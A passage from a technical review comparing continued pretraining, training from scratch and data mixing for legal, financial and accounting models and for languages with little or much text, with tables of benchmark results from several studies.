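| | General, then legal | 67.5 | 76.1 | 71.5 | 5.3 |
| | Legal from scratch | 63.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 6.5 |
| Large (396 million parameters) | General | 68.6 | 76.9 | 73.9 | 5.7 |
| | General, then legal | 69.3 | 78.6 | 74.8 | 11.8 |
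| | Legal from scratch | 63.4 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 10.5 |

Continued pretraining beat the general model in all eight comparisons, usually by 1 to 3 points. Training from scratch did best only for the smaller model on the two search tasks, where exact legal vocabulary probably matters most. (Both from-scratch models have the same subject score, down to the margin of error, so one of the two may be a copying mistake.)

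These models were trained at a learning rate of up to 0.0003, 30 times the rate in the software study, so a low rate does not explain why training from scratch did worse here. Stammbach attributes the change since 2021 partly to ModernBERT's much longer general training and partly to its vocabulary, which needs only 1.9 percent more tokens than a legal vocabulary to represent Supreme Court opinions. That leaves less to gain from a specialized vocabulary.

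Input length mattered more than the legal corpus. Raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved the general base model's subject score by 8.5 points, compared with 2.2 points from legal pretraining. At 512 tokens, the from-scratch base model was 3.6 points ahead of the general one, so which of the two scored higher depended on the input length.

Legal text can also be too narrow. After continued pretraining on US court opinions, the large model completed sentences about US crimes and legal terms more accurately but did worse on terms from the European Court of Human Rights. US opinions would therefore be mismatched text for a European lawyer.

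Most developers of legal models now start from a general one. According to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many also mix in general text to limit forgetting. The developers of a Chinese legal model, *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026), used 20 percent legal text and 80 percent general text. For Turkish, the *Mecellem Models* (2026) project trained masked-word models from scratch on 112.7 billion mostly Turkish tokens and adapted other models in four phases. More text in the right language does not always help. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), researchers found no significant difference between summaries of court rulings written by versions of Llama 2 with and without extra Icelandic pretraining, though they had expected the version with it to write the best ones.

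### Law, medicine and accounting in Portuguese

Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared continued pretraining on a Portuguese web corpus of 58 billion tokens with continued pretraining on only the relevant part of it. A classifier scored every page from 0 to 5 for legal, medical and accounting content, and the researchers selected 8.4 billion tokens for each field. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters for 58.7 billion tokens, which meant one pass over the whole corpus or seven passes over a selection. They then tested the models on Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024, measuring the perplexity of the correct answer's letter.

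The specialized models did better in all three fields at every size. On the bar exam, the 14-billion-parameter model reached its lowest perplexity after 12.6 billion tokens of legal text, or one and a half passes, while training on the whole corpus took 4.3 times as many tokens. The smallest model needed 33.6 billion legal tokens, or four passes, and training on the whole corpus took only 1.6 times as many.

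Larger models therefore gained more computing efficiency from specialization. The researchers had expected the benefit to shrink with model size, because a larger network has room for both general and specialized knowledge. The gap in perplexity also widened with model size in medicine and accounting, though not clearly in law. Four model sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on the same exam used to compare the models, which inflates the scores of both kinds of model.

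The models trained on the whole corpus did better on exams in other subjects, which suggests that the classifier had selected text about law rather than just better-written pages. The larger specialized models also lost less of their English knowledge than the models trained on the whole corpus, because they reached their best checkpoint after fewer steps.

### Finance

*BloombergGPT* (2023) introduced a language model built by the financial data company Bloomberg. According to *FinGPT* (2023), a project to build open financial models, BloombergGPT has about 50 billion parameters and was trained on 708 billion tokens, including financial text that Bloomberg had collected over many years. Training took 650,000 processor hours and cost about $2.67 million. The model beat existing models by a wide margin on tasks such as judging the sentiment of financial text and answering questions about it.

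This result dates from a time when training a large specialized model from scratch could still be worthwhile. It is weak evidence about the value of financial text, because the competing models came from other developers and differed in more than their training data. The FinGPT paper also notes that such a model goes out of date quickly as markets change and is expensive to retrain.

Later work on finance has turned to continued pretraining, which trains an existing model further on financial text. Peña and Herbold cite FinPythia, a 2024 model that improved on financial tasks this way. Training on a well-chosen part of the financial corpus also kept its scores on general tests from falling. Gu and colleagues used the same method.

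The most recent controlled comparison close to finance is the Portuguese accounting experiment. Most pages in that corpus scored between 0 and 1 for accounting content, so the researchers had to set the cutoff at 1.0, compared with 3 for law, to collect 8.4 billion tokens. Much of the selected text may have had little to do with accounting. The specialized models still did better on the accountants' exams, which had 199 questions in total.

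### Languages with little text

Two studies from Apple found that adding English text helps a good deal when a developer has little text in the target language. Under the coverage bound, English should be of little use, since an English corpus contains almost nothing in that language.

Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026), in *Mix, Don't Tune*, trained about 1,000 models on 200 million tokens of Arabic, either alone or mixed with English that never repeated. They compared the mixture with careful tuning of the learning rate and weight decay. The table shows how much each approach lowered the loss on held-out Arabic. The last two columns show how many times as large the Arabic corpus would have to be for Arabic-only training to match the mixture, in loss and in accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions that the researchers machine-translated.

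| Parameters | Best share of Arabic | Lower loss from tuning | Lower loss from English | Equivalent Arabic, by loss | Equivalent Arabic, by science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 100% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| 380 million | 33% | 1.2% | 5.7% | × 2.1 | × 2.0 |
| 600 million | 14% | 0.9% | 8.7% | × 2.6 | × 3.1 |
| 1.43 billion | 10% | 3.1% | 12.9% | × 3.2 | × 8.1 |

Adding English text did not help the smallest model, which did not overfit the Arabic text. Its large vocabulary table takes up most of its parameters, leaving only about 23 million for everything else. For the larger models, adding English helped several times as much as tuning did. A mixed model with 600 million parameters had a lower loss on Arabic than a tuned Arabic-only model with 1.43 billion. The best shares of Arabic correspond to training budgets of 20 passes over the Arabic text for the two middle sizes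 and 50 for the largest, compared with 15 to 20 in the German repetition runs.

Loss understated the benefit of adding English. With 1.43 billion parameters, the Arabic-only model was trained on 18.4 billion Arabic tokens, counting repeats, and answered 33.6 percent of the science questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The mixed model was trained on half as many Arabic tokens and answered 41.4 percent correctly. Jeha and colleagues suggest that English keeps the model from overfitting, which lowers the loss, and supplies facts that the 200 million tokens of Arabic do not contain, which shows up only in the question scores.

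Arabic shows a crossover too. On loss, a 600-million-parameter model trained only on 500 million Arabic tokens matched the best mixture containing 200 million Arabic tokens. On science questions, the largest Arabic-only model needed about 2 billion tokens to score slightly higher than the mixed one. The comparison also involves unequal compute, since the largest model had a budget of 97 billion tokens with mixed data and 20 billion with Arabic alone.

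*Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (Seto, ter Hoeve et al., 2024) found a larger exchange rate for German. The models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on about 100 billion tokens. In the mixed runs, 5 percent of those tokens were German, repeated from a set of 250 million, which is about as much text as some 20 languages each have in the multilingual version of C4. On six question-answering tests translated into German, adding ordinary English web text worked about as well as having 5 billion tokens of German. Adding the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu worked about as well as having around 10 billion. The tests probably favour English text, because the questions were first written in English.

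The subject of the English text mattered more than its quality. Selecting English pages for quality improved the German scores by less than 1 point, while selecting pages on the subjects of the tests improved them by 2 points. Better English text helped in the Indo-European languages tested (German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Chinese text helped Japanese more than English text did.

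With only 250 million tokens of German, doubling the model to 2.7 billion parameters helped little. The gain was twice as large with a billion tokens of German. Generic text in another language therefore does not remove the need for more text in the target language as the model grows.

### Languages with a lot of text

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025), in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, tested whether a developer with more than 100 billion tokens in a language still benefits from starting with an English model. Portuguese makes up about 2 percent of the pages in Common Crawl, and three crawls gave them roughly 120 billion tokens after cleaning. They used this text to continue the pretraining of TinyLlama, an English model with 1.1 billion parameters, and to train the same network from scratch. They evaluated the models on 14 Portuguese tasks, with scores scaled so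 that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100.

| Training | Portuguese score |
|---|---|
| 120 billion Portuguese tokens | 11.7 |
| 240 billion (two passes over the same text) | 14.9 |
| 1 trillion English tokens | 17.4 |
| 2 trillion English tokens | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion English, then 120 billion Portuguese | 27.1 |

The English-only models beat the Portuguese-only ones on Portuguese tests. Half of the tasks are translations from English, which may have helped the English models. But after the English phase, training on Portuguese text raised the score by 9.7 points, while another trillion tokens of English raised it by only 3.5. Per token, the gain from Portuguese was about 23 times as large.

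Almeida and colleagues also found that a stricter filter helped only until the text began to repeat. The filter left 78 billion tokens. For about the first 80 billion tokens of training, the model trained on them did better than one trained on unfiltered text, but its score then fell.

*ATLAS* measures how much data it takes for training from scratch to overtake fine-tuning a multilingual model, using two-billion-parameter models in eight languages. The fine-tuned models were better at first, but the from-scratch models overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers have no explanation for the differences between languages, and they warn that a different starting model would move the crossover. Their multilingual mixture had 5 percent English and 1.4 percent of each of the other tested languages. FineWeb2 has only about 55 billion tokens of Arabic,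 so many languages cannot reach the crossover with new text.

The same project measured how much one language helps another. The researchers trained models on equal parts of two languages and counted the tokens each needed to match the loss of a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. A score of zero means the second language contributed nothing, and a negative score means it hurt. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not, although some closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 targets. Mixing in a second language therefore usually hurts when the target language has 42 billion tokens of its own text, whereas it helped Arabic a great deal at 200 million tokens.

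### Where the prediction fails

The table compares the fields. The coverage shares for software and US law assume one copy of each text in a web corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

| Field | Coverage share | In-domain tokens | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about software | About 0.2% | 18.5 billion | Continued pretraining, little better than the released model |
| US court opinions | About 0.2% | 17 billion | Continued pretraining, except in some search tasks for a small model |
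| Law in Portuguese | 14% of the Portuguese corpus | 8.4 billion | Continued pretraining on legal pages alone |
| Accounting in Portuguese | Low; most pages score 0 to 1 | 8.4 billion, loosely related | Continued pretraining on the selected pages alone |
| Finance (BloombergGPT) | Unknown | Part of 708 billion | Training from scratch, against the models of 2023 |
| Arabic | Close to zero in English text | 200 million | Mixing with English, above 150 million parameters |
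| German | Close to zero in English text | 250 million | Mixing with English |
| Portuguese | 2% of Common Crawl | 120 billion | English pretraining, then Portuguese |
| Eight languages in *ATLAS* | 1.4% each (English 5%) | Up to hundreds of billions | Fine-tuning below 144 billion tokens, from scratch above 283 billion |

Corpus size is a weaker guide to whether to train from scratch than the PubMed Central experiment suggested. The US law and Portuguese corpora both had far more than 7 billion tokens, but training from scratch still did worse than adapting a general model in most tests. The PubMed models had to fit their web pretraining into a budget of 120 billion tokens, whereas the general models used for law and Portuguese had already trained on one or two trillion.

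The results for Portuguese legal text don't match the coverage bound. Legal pages made up 14 percent of the corpus, so under the bound the harm from wrong proportions should be negligible. Training on the legal pages alone still gave better results than training on the whole corpus, and the largest model reached them in less than a quarter of the steps. The bound assumes perfect predictors, and these models, like those in the clustered-sampling experiments, were far from perfect.

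The coverage bound fails in the other direction for Arabic and German, since English text contains almost none of either language and still helped. The bound counts only text from the target distribution, but a model can learn a fact about magnets from an English page and use it to answer an Arabic question. Neither coverage share nor corpus size measures this transfer.
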